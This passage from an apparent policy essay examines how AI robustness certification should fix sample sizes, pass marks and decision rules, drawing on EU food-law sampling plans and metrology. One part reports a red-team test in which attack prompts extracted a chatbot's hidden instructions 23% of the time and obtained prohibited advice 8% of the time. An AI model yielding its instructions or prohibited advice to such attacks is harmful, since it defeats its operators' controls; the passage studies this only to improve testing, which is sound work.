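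In each case, the system counts as robust if the measured value is below the threshold. The draft also has measures of how well separated the data are and how curved the system's output space is, but it recommends them only for comparing models.

All three verdicts can depend on the number of samples. Wang and colleagues measured the performance drop for ReCode and found that it grew with the number of draws. The failure rate depends on what counts as a test instance, which the draft does not define. If each perturbed input is one instance, System A has a failure rate of 2%. If an instance is an original input together with all thirty of its perturbations, and one error fails it, the rate is 14.9%. With a threshold of 5%, System A is robust under the first definition but not the second, and a tester could defend either.

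The violation probability has the opposite problem, since a small sample makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose the critical probability for an input is 1% and the system fails on 2% of perturbations. A tester who draws ten perturbations will see no failures 82% of the time, estimate the probability at zero and declare the system robust. The chance of seeing no failures falls to 13% with 100 draws and below 1% with 1,000. The draft doesn't specify whether the tester should compare the threshold with the estimate itself or with an upper limit that allows for chance.

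It also has no rule for close results. The system "shall be considered robust" if the value is lower than the threshold, so a tester who has drawn too few samples cannot withhold a verdict. Confidence intervals appear only once, in an example about retraining a model on resampled data.

The closest thing to a sample size is in a passage on AI agents that act in a sequence of steps, which says testers should use "a sufficient number of sequences" to cover the possible ones. Another passage covers Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates a network's uncertainty by running it many times with different parts switched off. That passage lists taking fewer samples as a way to save computing time but gives no minimum.

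The table compares the draft with the list of what a test protocol must state.

| Item | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | Representative data, with written reasons for the choice. No minimum number |
| Sampling budget | Nothing |
| Perturbation type and strength | A formal description with a justification, and a record of any tool or algorithm that transforms the data |
| Changed meaning | Paired inputs should differ only in the property under test. No procedure for checking this |
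| Duplicates and rejected draws | Nothing |
| Random seed | Nothing |
| System version and precision | Testers should check whether a change of hardware or numerical precision breaks a threshold |
| Grader | Metrics that suit the task. Nothing on the grader's own errors |
| Pass mark | A threshold set before the test and justified. Nothing on rounding or a margin for chance |
| Repeatability and reproducibility | Nothing |
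| Records | Written reasons for thresholds and datasets. No duty to keep every answer |

The draft has good reason not to fix the number of samples, k, for all systems. It covers neural networks that handle images, speech, text, sensor readings and tables, and a number that suits a test on misspelled text would make no sense for heart monitors. But it should still require providers to report k, which would take them almost no effort.

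Two other features of the draft make the omission worse. First, an organisation that sets no threshold at the beginning may set one during development, after looking at the system's baseline performance, so it can choose one that the system just meets. Second, once the system is in operation, the organisation must regularly collect new data and test against the same thresholds. If it used worst-of-k accuracy and drew more perturbations per input than before release, an unchanged system would appear to have deteriorated.

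### A pass mark for software pipelines

Companies that want to automate their compliance checks have to turn "appropriate" into a number themselves. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose a framework of 43 automatic checks that run before a company releases a generative AI system and while it operates. Nine of them concern robustness. They use this pass mark:

pass mark = the larger of (floor) and (claimed baseline − permitted drop)

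The claimed baseline is the level of robustness stated in the provider's technical documentation. The permitted drop is the largest deterioration the provider declares tolerable. The floor comes from the state of the art, for example a published benchmark such as HELM, or a harmonised standard once there is one. If the baseline is 92%, the permitted drop is 4 points and the floor is 85%, the pass mark is 88%. If the provider claims a baseline of only 86%, the subtraction gives 82%, so the 85% floor applies. A provider can therefore lower its pass mark as far as the floor by claiming a lower baseline.

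The scheme's main advantage is that the provider records all three numbers with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the choice remains subjective and aim only to make it visible. However, the three inputs do not include the number of samples, and without it the formula does not work for worst-of-k accuracy. Suppose System A's provider documents a baseline of 90.9%, measured at k = 10, and permits a drop of 5 points, which sets the pass mark at 85.9%. A later test at k = 100 gives 77.3%, so the system fails even though it has not changed.

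The reverse is more dangerous, because an update tested at a much smaller k than the baseline can pass even if it fails far more often.

Paul and Nandy's own test counts each attack separately, so it measures an average, and a larger test doesn't lower the expected score. They tried 200 attack prompts on a chatbot that gives advice in a regulated field. The attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and obtained prohibited advice 8% of the time. According to the paper, both figures "exceeded" the pass mark. But the pass mark applies to pass rates, where higher is better, and an 8% attack success rate is a 92% pass rate. Presumably they mean the chatbot did too badly to pass. They don't give the floor, baseline or permitted drop for this chatbot, so readers can't check the verdict.

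The rule also doesn't account for chance. If we treat the 200 prompts as a random sample of possible attacks, 16 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13% for the true success rate. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the prompts were a mixture of known attack types and templates. The size of the suite matters most for a system slightly below the pass mark, such as one with a true pass rate of 88% when the pass mark is 90%.

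| Attack prompts in the suite | Chance that the system passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 56% |
| 200 | 23% |
| 2,000 | below 1% |

A provider with a slightly substandard system would therefore have the best chance of passing with a small test suite. An allowance for uncertainty would remove that incentive, because a smaller suite would need a larger allowance.

Paul and Nandy allow for chance elsewhere in the same framework. Their human oversight check calculates how many of the chatbot's answers people must review to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. By that calculation, the company's rate of 50 in 12,000 was far too low. Their bias check uses significance tests corrected for multiple comparisons. The same approach would work for the robustness check, and the suite size could become another declared input.

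The evidence for the framework comes from two deployed systems. The checks caught all twelve problems that expert auditors had found by hand, and for the chatbot they took 18 hours of labour instead of 72. This suggests that the checks find the gaps experts look for, such as missing adversarial tests. It does not show that the pass marks are set at the right level, because there was no independent measure of how robust either system needed to be.

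Paul and Nandy wrote for companies that faced a deadline of 2 August 2026 and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus has since postponed the deadline to December 2027 for Paul and Nandy's high-risk chatbot, which they classify under creditworthiness assessment.

### What the robustness studies recommend

*Lost in Vagueness* traces the missing detail to conflicting instructions. A report from the Commission's research centre calls for a small number of horizontal standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies instead calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including test procedures, and for domain-specific rules where relevant. Because robustness depends heavily on a system's use, data and model type, *Lost in Vagueness* doubts that horizontal standards can meet that request.

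It proposes several layers instead. Horizontal standards would set common principles and terms. Standards for each domain would list the perturbations that matter there, their causes and ways to reduce the damage. Below these, the standards bodies would keep a repository of good practice covering tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions to it.

The domain layer is the natural place to set k, the number of samples, because the right number depends on how often people use a system and how much harm an error does. The repository is less suitable because its recommended number could change from one year to the next, and certificates from different years would then be comparable only if each recorded the version of the guidance used.

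*Lost in Vagueness* also cites the checklist that assessors use to decide whether a standard satisfies the Commission's request. One criterion is that the mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices. A robustness standard that set a worst-of-k pass mark without specifying k would be hard to reconcile with this criterion.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes 44 requirements for a robustness audit, based on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. Several are relevant to sample size. An audit should state what it measures, how, under which conditions and what result is acceptable. It should record the settings of its tools and the reasons for them. It should have enough data to assess each relevant group and condition reliably. If limited resources force the auditors to run fewer tests, they should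 limit their conclusion to what they assessed.

Practitioners agreed with 81% of the statements they rated, and every requirement had at least 71% agreement. This is weaker support than it looks, because few people would disagree that an audit should have enough data, and the survey did not ask how much is enough. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. Forty per cent had less than a year of experience in assessing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. Only about 8% of the people invited replied.

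In the written comments, some respondents warned against burdening low-risk systems, and one proposed tiering requirements by risk. For worst-of-k accuracy, that could mean a larger k for a system that screens patients than for one that sorts photographs. Others opposed requiring the same methods everywhere but supported common metrics and reporting rules. A rule that fixes k within each tier and lets each domain choose its perturbations would satisfy both groups.

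The advice to draw more limited conclusions from fewer tests works well for an average, because a smaller sample only makes the estimate less certain. Worst-of-k accuracy can be higher with a smaller k, so an auditor who cut k to save money could lift a system over the pass mark, and disclosing the smaller test would not undo that. The rule therefore has to tie the pass mark to the number of samples, as food law does in its sampling plans.

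## Can a pass mark work if the number of samples is written into it?

A pass mark can work if the rule also states the number of samples. Two laboratories can both check whether a system is right on all 30 sampled perturbations for 85% of inputs, but they cannot both check "85% worst-case accuracy" without an agreed number of samples. The rule-maker still has to justify choosing 30 and decide what happens to systems so close to 85% that chance determines whether they pass.

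### Sampling plans in food law

EU food law has written the number of samples into its pass marks since 2006. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 2073/2005* (2005) limits bacteria and their toxins in food, and each limit has a sampling plan that sets n, the number of units the producer tests from a batch, and c, the number of those that may fail. According to the preamble, each limit needs a plan "to ensure harmonised implementation". Results also depend on the laboratory method, so the regulation sets a reference method for each limit. The equivalent in a robustness test would be a fixed perturbation sampler and a fixed grader.

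The examples below come from the July 2026 consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

| Food | Bacterium | Units tested (n) | Failures allowed (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, milk powder, cooked prawns, pre-cut fruit | Salmonella | 5 | 0 |
| Ready-to-eat food for infants | Listeria monocytogenes | 10 | 0 |
| Dried infant formula | Salmonella | 30 | 0 |
| Chicken carcases at the slaughterhouse | Campylobacter | 50 | 10 (20 until the end of 2019, then 15 until the end of 2024) |

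For Salmonella in these foods, a unit is a 25-gram portion. If one unit of ice cream out of five tests positive, the producer must withdraw or recall the batch. (If the batch has not yet reached the shops, a treatment that kills the bacteria may save it.)

The Salmonella plans have the same structure as worst-of-k accuracy. A test input corresponds to a batch and its perturbations to the units, and a single failure is enough to reject the input or batch. The robustness score then calculates the share of inputs that pass, a step that food law does not have.

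Producers with a good safety record may test fewer units in routine checks. But when a particular batch is being judged, the plan is a minimum, and a producer may use another procedure only if it convinces the authority that the guarantees are at least equivalent. The same split would suit AI systems. A provider could use a handful of perturbations per input for monitoring but would need the full number for a certificate. Setting a minimum is safe because extra samples can only make the test harder to pass.

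In the Campylobacter row, the EU tightened its rule by cutting the allowed failures from 20 to 15 to 10 while keeping n at 50. A slaughterhouse with 30% of its carcases over the limit passes 95% of the time under the oldest rule, 57% under the next and 8% under the current one. Because n stayed the same, the slaughterhouse can check its 2019 results against the 2025 limit on failures. For worst-of-k accuracy, the equivalent is to raise the pass mark and keep k fixed.

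### How much a plan lets through

Inspectors describe a sampling plan by its operating characteristic curve, which the US Code of Federal Regulations, *7 CFR Part 43*, defines as the probability of acceptance at each level of quality. For the Salmonella plans, this probability is (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of contaminated units in the batch and n is the number of units sampled. The formula assumes the producer picks units at random and the laboratory never misses a contaminated one.

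| Share of units contaminated | Chance of passing with 5 units | Chance of passing with 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 77% | 21% |
| 10% | 59% | 4% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | almost 0% |

A plan can accept an item that does not meet the requirement or reject one that does. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republishes from a joint committee of measurement bodies, calls the probability of the first error consumer's risk and the probability of the second producer's risk.

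Suppose a batch with 1% of its units contaminated is acceptable and a batch with 10% is not. If five units are tested and no positives are allowed, the chance of rejecting the acceptable batch (the producer's risk) is 5%, and the chance of passing the unacceptable one (the consumer's risk) is 59%. With thirty units, the risks are 26% and 4%. A producer would therefore choose to test five units, while a parent buying infant formula would choose thirty. Testing 50 units and allowing one positive would bring the risks to about 9% and 3%, which is better for both sides than the 30-unit plan.

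The number of allowed failures matters as much as the number of samples. Until the end of 2009, EU countries could let meat intended for cooking pass with one positive unit out of five if producers labelled it and sold it only on the national market. A batch with 10% of its units contaminated would pass 92% of the time under that exemption, compared with 59% under the ordinary rule.

Fixing the pass mark and the number of samples does not guarantee that they protect the right people. Leprêtre (2026) describes a dispute over sampling plans in the Asian regional standards of the Codex Alimentarius, the international body for food standards. New Zealand objected that the plans were based on producers' risk rather than consumers' risk, and so might be unsuitable for protecting health. The Codex committee on sampling advised the regional committee to consider reviewing the plans in all its product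 standards. A regulator that sets k for robustness tests should expect the same argument, and publishing the curve along with the number would help.

### Choosing the budget from expected use

Worst-of-k accuracy has a practical meaning when we know how often each question will recur. If each question reaches a system k times, each time in new random wording, expected worst-of-k accuracy is the expected share of questions that the system answers correctly every time. So if each question will come up about 30 times, a tester can set k = 30 and use the score to forecast that share.

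Suppose a benefits office has a chatbot that answers 1,000 standard questions, each asked 30 times a month. If the chatbot behaves like the invented System A from earlier, about 851 questions will get no wrong answers that month and 149 will get at least one. These counts are more informative to the office than "average robustness of 98%", and this is the best argument for fixing the number of samples.

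For the forecast to be accurate, the sampled perturbations have to resemble the ways people vary their questions, and the test questions have to resemble the ones people ask. Both are hard to check before the system is in use, but afterwards an operator could compare the forecast with the system's logs.

The expected score also depends on the period. Over a year, each question comes up 360 times, and System A's expected score at k = 360 is 70.5%. Nothing about the chatbot makes a month a better period than a year. A regulator could use the time between reviews as the period, since the operator can correct faults at each review.

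In real use, some questions recur more often than others. If half of them come up once a month and the other half 59 times, the average is still 30, but the expected share without a failure is 89.5%, compared with 85.1% if every question came up 30 times. This is because the curve of score against k is steepest at the start, so the score rises more for the rarely asked questions than it falls for the frequently asked ones. A test at the average exposure therefore underestimates the share without a failure, unless the questions people ask most are also the ones the system finds hardest.

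Whether this is the right forecast depends on how wrong answers cause harm. In the benefits office, 30,000 questions a month at 98% accuracy produce about 600 wrong answers. If each one causes one person to lose their payment, the total of 600 matters most, and average robustness measures it directly. If one wrong answer on a topic means that staff must contact everyone who asked about it, the 149 affected topics matter more. A rule-maker should use worst-of-k accuracy only if they can explain why a second failure on the same input matters less than the first.

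For a chatbot with millions of users, a common question may recur more times than any laboratory could test it. By the exposure argument, any k a laboratory could use would then be too small, so the regulator would do better with a rule that limits p itself.

### Objections to a fixed budget

The number of samples is a convention, since nothing in the mathematics favours 30 over 25 or 50. The sample sizes in food law, 5 units for ice cream and 30 for infant formula, are also conventions. They work because everyone uses the same ones and the stricter plan applies to the more vulnerable consumers. For AI systems, expected exposure narrows the choice but still leaves a wide range, because a month of use and a year of use give very different sample counts.

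Such a convention also becomes outdated, because as systems improve, their failures become rarer and a test with k = 30 will miss more of them. Raising the pass mark hardly helps. The regulator would eventually have to raise k and accept that old and new scores are not comparable. EU food law provides for reviews of its criteria as science and contamination levels change, and a robustness rule would need the same provision.

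The same systems can rank differently under different sample budgets. System A beats System B up to k = 17 and loses to it from k = 18. This is acceptable if the budget reflects how people will use the system, but it is a problem for a buyer who relies on the same certificate for a different use. A laboratory that has drawn 100 perturbations per input could list the scores at k = 1, 10 and 100 on the certificate with almost no extra work. The rule could also require a minimum score at more than one of these values of k.

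**Developers can tune a system to the known budget and sampler.** Drawing the random seed after the system is submitted prevents training on the exact perturbations, but a developer can still optimize for the score. At k = 30, a developer who cares only about the certificate would ignore the inputs that fail users most often. Cutting the failure probability of System A's worst inputs from 0.5 to 0.2 would remove three in ten of its errors but leave the score practically unchanged, because those inputs would still almost certainly fail at least once in 30 draws. Halving the failure probability of its inputs with p = 0.01 would remove only a twentieth of its errors but raise the expected score by 2.4 points.

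The remedy is to set a minimum for average robustness as well. Food law combines limits in a similar way for histamine, a toxin that forms in fish such as tuna and mackerel. The producer tests nine samples. Their mean must be at most 100 mg/kg, no more than two may lie between 100 and 200, and none may exceed 200. A system that had to reach 85% on worst-of-30 accuracy and 98% on average robustness could not neglect its worst inputs as easily.

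Tuning to the sampler is harder to prevent. Training a model on thousands of random typos will improve its accuracy on typos in general, but perhaps not on paraphrases or dialect. The rule can only cover the kinds of variation that the sampler includes.

One objection is that random draws do not represent a user who is searching for failures. This objection is correct within limits. Stronger searches by Engstrom and colleagues and by Uesato and colleagues found many failures that weaker tests had missed.

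Raising k does not solve this, because the score is the share of inputs that survive, and an attacker who can choose the input needs only one that fails. One in fifty of System A's inputs fails half the time, so an attacker who finds such an input succeeds after two tries on average. A fixed k is suitable for accidents, but a certificate based on it should state that it does not cover attacks. Attacks need a separate test in which the tester adapts each attempt to the system's earlier answers.

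A tester can still sample at random from the places where failures are most likely. When EU slaughterhouses test carcases of cattle or pigs for Salmonella, they pick the animals at random but swab the areas most likely to carry the bacteria. A robustness tester could likewise draw only from the kinds of perturbation that caused most failures in earlier systems. The test would then find more faults, but its score would no longer predict how well the system performs in ordinary use.

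Readers may wrongly take a pass as a guarantee against every perturbation. About 85% of System A's inputs pass 30 draws, and more than one in six of those can still fail under some other perturbation. Five clean units from a batch of ice cream are even weaker evidence, since a batch with 45% of its units contaminated would produce them 5% of the time.

Food law deals with this by not relying on the test alone. The European Commission's preamble attributes food safety mainly to prevention, such as good hygiene and control of the critical steps in production, and treats testing as a check that these measures work. It also cites a 2003 opinion from the Commission's scientific advisers that testing finished products for one dangerous strain of E. coli was unlikely to reduce the risk to consumers much. Authorities can always take further samples from food that has passed. A robustness certificate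 should likewise claim only what its test showed. "The system made no error in 30 random rewordings for 85% of test questions" is harder to misread than "robust".

### Scores close to the pass mark

Fixing the number of samples doesn't remove chance from the result. System A's expected score at k = 30 is 85.1%, and two honest testers disagree nearly half the time about whether it reaches 85%.

Laboratories in other fields handle such cases with a decision rule, which states how they account for measurement uncertainty when they declare that a product conforms. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to define the rule clearly, agree it with the customer unless the specification already contains one, and report which rule it applied. ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains these requirements in its *Guidelines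 on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). It expects the laboratory and customer to agree the rule before any measurements are taken, because the same result can pass under one rule and fail under another.

This arrangement assumes that whoever specifies the rule also bears the risk. In product certification, the laboratory's customer is usually the manufacturer, while the people harmed by a wrongly certified system are its users. The regulator should therefore write the decision rule into the law. ILAC tells laboratories to follow such a rule where legislation contains one.

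The methods apply only to a property with what OIML's guide calls "an essentially unique true value". Worst-case accuracy does not meet this condition when the number of samples, k, is not stated, because its expected value is different for every k. Once the rule fixes k, the sampler and the inputs, the expected score is a single number that a laboratory can estimate.

The simplest decision rule is to pass any system that scores at least 85%. Metrologists call this simple acceptance or shared risk. For a result right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is as high as 50%.

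A guard band, the usual way to reduce the chance of a wrong pass, moves the passing score away from the limit. Laboratories usually set its width as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty, U, which is typically twice the standard deviation of the measurement. With 1,000 inputs, System A's score has a standard deviation of 0.65 points, so U is 1.3 points. The table below lists ILAC's bounds on the risk of a wrong pass alongside System A's chances.

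| Guard band | Score needed | Risk of a wrong pass, one test | System A passes one test | System A passes at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | under 50% | 61% | 94% |
| 0.83 × U (1.1 points) | 86.1% | under 5% | 8% | 22% |
| U (1.3 points) | 86.3% | under 2.5% | 4% | 12% |
| 1.5 × U (1.9 points) | 86.9% | under 0.16% | 0.4% | 1% |

The guard band makes certification harder for manufacturers. System A's expected score is 0.13 points above 85%, so it meets the requirement, but a guard band of 1.1 points rejects it 92% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing one test, a system needs an expected score of about 86.9% with the guard band, compared with 85.8% without it. Every pass-or-fail rule must trade off wrong passes against wrong rejections. A regulator that finds the guard band too harsh can require more test inputs, because four times as many would halve both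 the standard deviation and the guard band. How to divide the remaining risk is a policy choice, as OIML's guide acknowledges.

A guard band can also protect the accused. In an example from the same guide, police using a radar with a 2% uncertainty issue speeding tickets in a 100 km/h zone only at 107 km/h or above, so that they can be 99.9% sure the driver was over the limit. The same reasoning could apply to withdrawing a robustness certificate. An authority might require 86.1% to issue one and withdraw it only if a later test falls below 83.9%. That would stop certificates from being issued and withdrawn by chance, but users would have to accept some systems that are slightly below standard.

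The rule should also fix the width of the guard band. If every laboratory used its own uncertainty, those with larger uncertainties would require higher scores, and a system could pass in one laboratory and fail in another with the same result. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by setting one guard band for all its laboratories, usually from their combined results in proficiency tests.

Such a guard band covers only the uncertainty included in its calculation. Results from the three laboratories with slightly different samplers had a standard deviation of 3.2 points. A guard band of 0.83 × U that covered this variation would be 5.3 points wide, so manufacturers would have to score 90.3% to prove 85%. Standardising the sampler would be much cheaper than requiring that margin.

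### Retests and inconclusive results

A manufacturer whose system fails will want to try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a system's expected score is exactly 85%, the lowest that meets the requirement. With the 1.1-point guard band, it passes a single test about 5% of the time, but passes at least one of three about 15% of the time. To keep the chance of passing at 5% over three attempts, the guard band would have to be about 1.4 points. The rule therefore has to state how many attempts it allows.

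A better rule is to average all the attempts instead of counting the best one. Suppose a system's expected score is 84%, one point below the pass mark, and there is no guard band. The system passes a single test about 8% of the time and at least one of three about 21% of the time, but the average of all three passes only about 0.5% of the time. Averaging also helps a system that is good enough to pass but scored low by chance.

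Testers must average the three scores rather than merge the perturbations. If they counted an input as passed only when the system was right on all 90 draws, they would be measuring worst-of-90 accuracy, and System A's expected score would drop to 78.1%.

EU slaughterhouses already use something close to averaging. They sample five carcases per session and judge the last ten sessions together, which gives the 50 samples in the plan. A bad session stays in the count for the next nine, so a slaughterhouse cannot erase it by testing again the next day.

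If a system has really changed, its old results should no longer count, because they describe a different product. The rule then has to define which changes qualify, or a manufacturer could alter one line of the system's instructions and start over. The authority also needs a record of every attempt at every laboratory. Otherwise a manufacturer could pay three laboratories to test the system and submit only the best report.

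Some scores are too close to the pass mark for a fair verdict of pass or fail. ILAC describes a scheme with four outcomes: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a pass mark of 85% and a guard band of 1.3 points on each side, a score of 86.3% or more is a pass, a score below 83.7% is a fail, and scores in between get a conditional verdict. System A would get a pass 4% of the time, a conditional pass 57%, a conditional fail 38% and a fail 1%. Its verdict would nearly always be conditional, correctly showing that the test had not settled whether it meets the pass mark.

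A regulator must then specify what happens after a conditional verdict. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, explicitly gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. The obvious step is to repeat the test and average the results. A system with an expected score of 86% needs about four complete tests to have a 90% chance of a clear pass, with the risk of a wrong pass kept at 5%. System A would need about 200 tests, or six million answers, to show that it is above the mark, because its margin is only 0.13 points.

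The rule therefore needs a limit on testing and a default verdict for when the manufacturer reaches that limit. For a system that screens patients or job applicants, the default should be refusal, because the manufacturer can improve the system and reapply, while the people it misjudges have no such remedy. For a low-risk product, a conditional pass with the score printed on the certificate may be enough.

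## Which measures keep the same target when more samples are drawn?

Drawing more samples makes an estimate of average robustness more precise without changing its target. The same is true of the share of inputs whose failure probability is within a stated tolerance, and of the certified radius, a distance within which a system's answer provably cannot change. In a worst-of-k test, drawing more samples also changes the quantity that the tester is estimating.

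With these measures, the regulator must still choose a number, such as a tolerance, a distance or an acceptable risk. That number is easier than k to justify to the people who will use the system, because it describes how the system must behave, whereas k describes how the tester worked.

### A tolerance for each input

Tolerance-based robustness is the share of test inputs whose failure probability p is at most the tolerance τ. For a given τ, this share depends on the system, the test set and the perturbation sampler, but not on how many perturbations the tester draws per input. In System A, the invented system from earlier, 70% of inputs never fail and 20% fail on 1% of perturbations, so the share is 90% at τ = 5% and 70% at τ = 0.5%. The critical probability in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is a tolerance of this kind.

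The choice of tolerance can reverse a ranking, just as the choice of k did. System B scores 88% at both tolerances, so System A leads at 5% and System B leads at 0.5%. But people can discuss a tolerance without knowing about sampling. If users ask a benefits chatbot each question 30 times a month, τ = 5% allows up to 1.5 wrong answers per question per month, and τ = 0.5% allows about one every seven months.

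A small change in tolerance can make the score jump if many inputs have nearly the same failure probability p. System A, for example, scores 90% at a tolerance of 1.1% and 70% at 0.9%. Failure probabilities probably vary more in real systems, but publishing the score at several tolerances would reveal any such jump.

### Testing a tolerance with no failures allowed

The tester never sees p, so the rule has to decide from the draws whether an input is within the tolerance. The simplest test passes an input only if the system is right on all k draws. An input with p = τ survives with probability (1 − τ)^k. We choose k to make this at most α, the accepted chance of wrongly passing an input that is over the tolerance:

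k ≥ ln α / ln(1 − τ)

The confidence level is 1 − α.

| Tolerance τ | Draws needed at 95% confidence | Draws needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

Worst-of-k accuracy is the share of inputs that pass this test. With k = 59, the test is for p ≤ 5% at 95% confidence.

Rearranging the formula gives the largest failure rate p that the tester cannot rule out after k draws with no failures, which is 1 − α^(1/k). At 95% confidence, this is 45% after five draws, 26% after ten and 9.5% after thirty. ReCode uses five draws for each type of change, so a coding task that passes all five could still fail on nearly half of such changes. When no failures are allowed, each extra draw tests a smaller tolerance, so the target of a worst-of-k score changes with k.

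### Allowing some failures

The zero-failure test rejects many inputs that are within the tolerance. System A's expected worst-of-59 accuracy is 81%, although 90% of its inputs have p ≤ 5%. The nine-point gap comes from inputs with p = 1%, 45% of which fail at least once in 59 draws.

If the tester draws more perturbations and still allows no failures, the gap widens. The remedy is to allow a few failures as the number of draws grows, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. After c failures in n draws, the upper bound on p is the value at which c or fewer failures would occur with probability α. The input passes if this bound is at most τ. With c = 0, the bound reduces to the formula above. With c = 1, it is the solution of

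(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = α

For 93 draws and α = 0.05, the solution is just under 5%, so an input can fail one draw and still pass.

| Draws per input | Failures allowed | Chance that an input with p = 1% passes | System A's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 81.1% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 85.2% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 87.4% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 89.3% |
| 311 | 9 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

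The score now rises with the number of draws and converges to the true value. More testing therefore helps a manufacturer with a good system, whereas it hurts under worst-of-k accuracy. The operating characteristic curve gets steeper with each row, but an input with p = 5% passes about 5% of the time in every row.

Inputs whose failure probability is exactly the tolerance τ rarely pass, however many draws the tester takes. If the regulator set τ at 1%, System A's expected score would be at most 71%, although 90% of its inputs meet the requirement. To fix this, the manufacturer would have to reduce the failure probability of the inputs at the tolerance.

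Drawing 311 samples for each of 1,000 inputs produces 311,000 answers, about five times as many as the zero-failure test needs. The tester can reduce this number by stopping sampling an input as soon as it has failed ten times, because its verdict can no longer change. For an input with p = 0.5, this takes about 20 draws.

Stopping early to pass an input is not safe. Suppose a manufacturer tests an input with 59 draws and no failures allowed, continues to 93 draws with one allowed if the input does not pass, and then to 124 with two allowed. An input with p = 5% would pass at one of these points 9.3% of the time instead of about 5%. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a study of ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain that a classical confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. They instead use confidence sequences, families of intervals that hold at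 every sample size at once. A tester who uses one can check the result after every draw and stop at any time, but needs somewhat more draws for the same precision.

### Confidence in one input and confidence in the score

The 95% in these tests applies to one input at a time. If all 1,000 inputs in a test set were just over the tolerance, about 50 would pass by chance. If F is the true share of inputs within the tolerance, the expected score S is at most F + α(1 − F), so F is at least (S − α)/(1 − α).

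The result also depends on which inputs were sampled for the test. Suppose 850 of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs pass. By the Clopper–Pearson method, at least 83.0% of all inputs in the pool would pass the same test, with 95% confidence. Putting 83.0% into the formula for F gives 82.1%, so the tester can claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 82.1% of inputs in the pool are within the tolerance.

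Most of the loss comes from the limited number of inputs. Raising the per-input confidence from 95% to 99.9% would almost eliminate the rest, but the zero-failure test would then need 135 draws per input instead of 59.

A user who relies on every individual certificate needs a stronger guarantee. If a tester certifies 50 inputs at 99% confidence each, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 39%. Dividing α by the number of inputs (a Bonferroni correction) brings that chance back to 1%, but here it would nearly double the number of draws each input needs. A pass mark on a share of inputs does not need this correction, because it already allows some inputs to be wrong.

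### Failures too rare to find by sampling

For a small tolerance τ, the zero-failure test needs about 3/τ draws at 95% confidence. Ray and Thakkar apply this to a failure probability of one in a billion, their example of an extremely high reliability target. Sampling alone would need about three billion runs without a failure, which would take 95 years at one run per second.

Proving part of the result with logic reduces the number of samples needed. One example is a safety monitor, a short program whose input is a whole number, usually a small one. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which occur in about 0.6% of runs.

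1. The tester runs the program a few times and notes which branch of the code each run follows.
2. An automatic solver proves that every input below 50 follows the same safe branch. This settles more than 99% of runs without further sampling.
3. The solver cannot settle the inputs of 50 or more, so the tester samples only from those. Each draw is 176 times as informative as a draw from all inputs.

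If the solver leaves a share w of runs unproved, the tester needs about 3w/τ clean runs instead of 3/τ. For a target τ of one in a billion, w = 0.001 reduces the number from three billion to three million, and w = 0.000001 reduces it to 3,000. If w is no larger than τ, the tester needs no further runs.

These figures are calculations. In an experiment with a less extreme target, the combined method reached a verdict on a program that classifies server load after about 520 runs, while plain sampling had not reached one after 200,000. When the event of interest affected more than about 1% of inputs, plain sampling took less computation. The guarantee also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs.

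A large neural network has no simple branches that a solver could close in this way, but a robustness tester can still avoid repeating tests whose results are already known. For example, the typo sampler from earlier leaves a five-word question unchanged in 59% of draws. If the system always gives the same answer to the same text, the tester can run the unchanged question once and then sample only changed versions. The zero-failure test for p ≤ 5% then needs 24 changed versions instead of 59 draws from the original sampler.

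Another method, multilevel splitting, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages, each much more likely than the failure itself. Suppose we add random noise to an image and want to know how often a classifier misclassifies the image. The margin is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, so a negative margin is a failure.

1. Draw 1,000 random perturbations, run the classifier on each and record the margins.
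2. Keep the 100 with the lowest margins. The highest margin among them is the first level, and about 10% of random perturbations fall below it.
3. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random, several times, and undo any change that takes its margin back above the level. The random changes must preserve the sampler's own probabilities, or the final estimate will be biased.
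4. Keep the lowest 100 of these, set a new level, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the copies have a negative margin, and multiply the fractions from all the stages together.

If five stages each keep 10% of the copies and 30% fail at the sixth, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^5 × 0.3, or three in a million. The estimate takes about 51,000 runs with ten small changes per copy. If the copies behave like independent draws, as in the ideal case, the typical error is about 22% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about seven million runs for the same precision.

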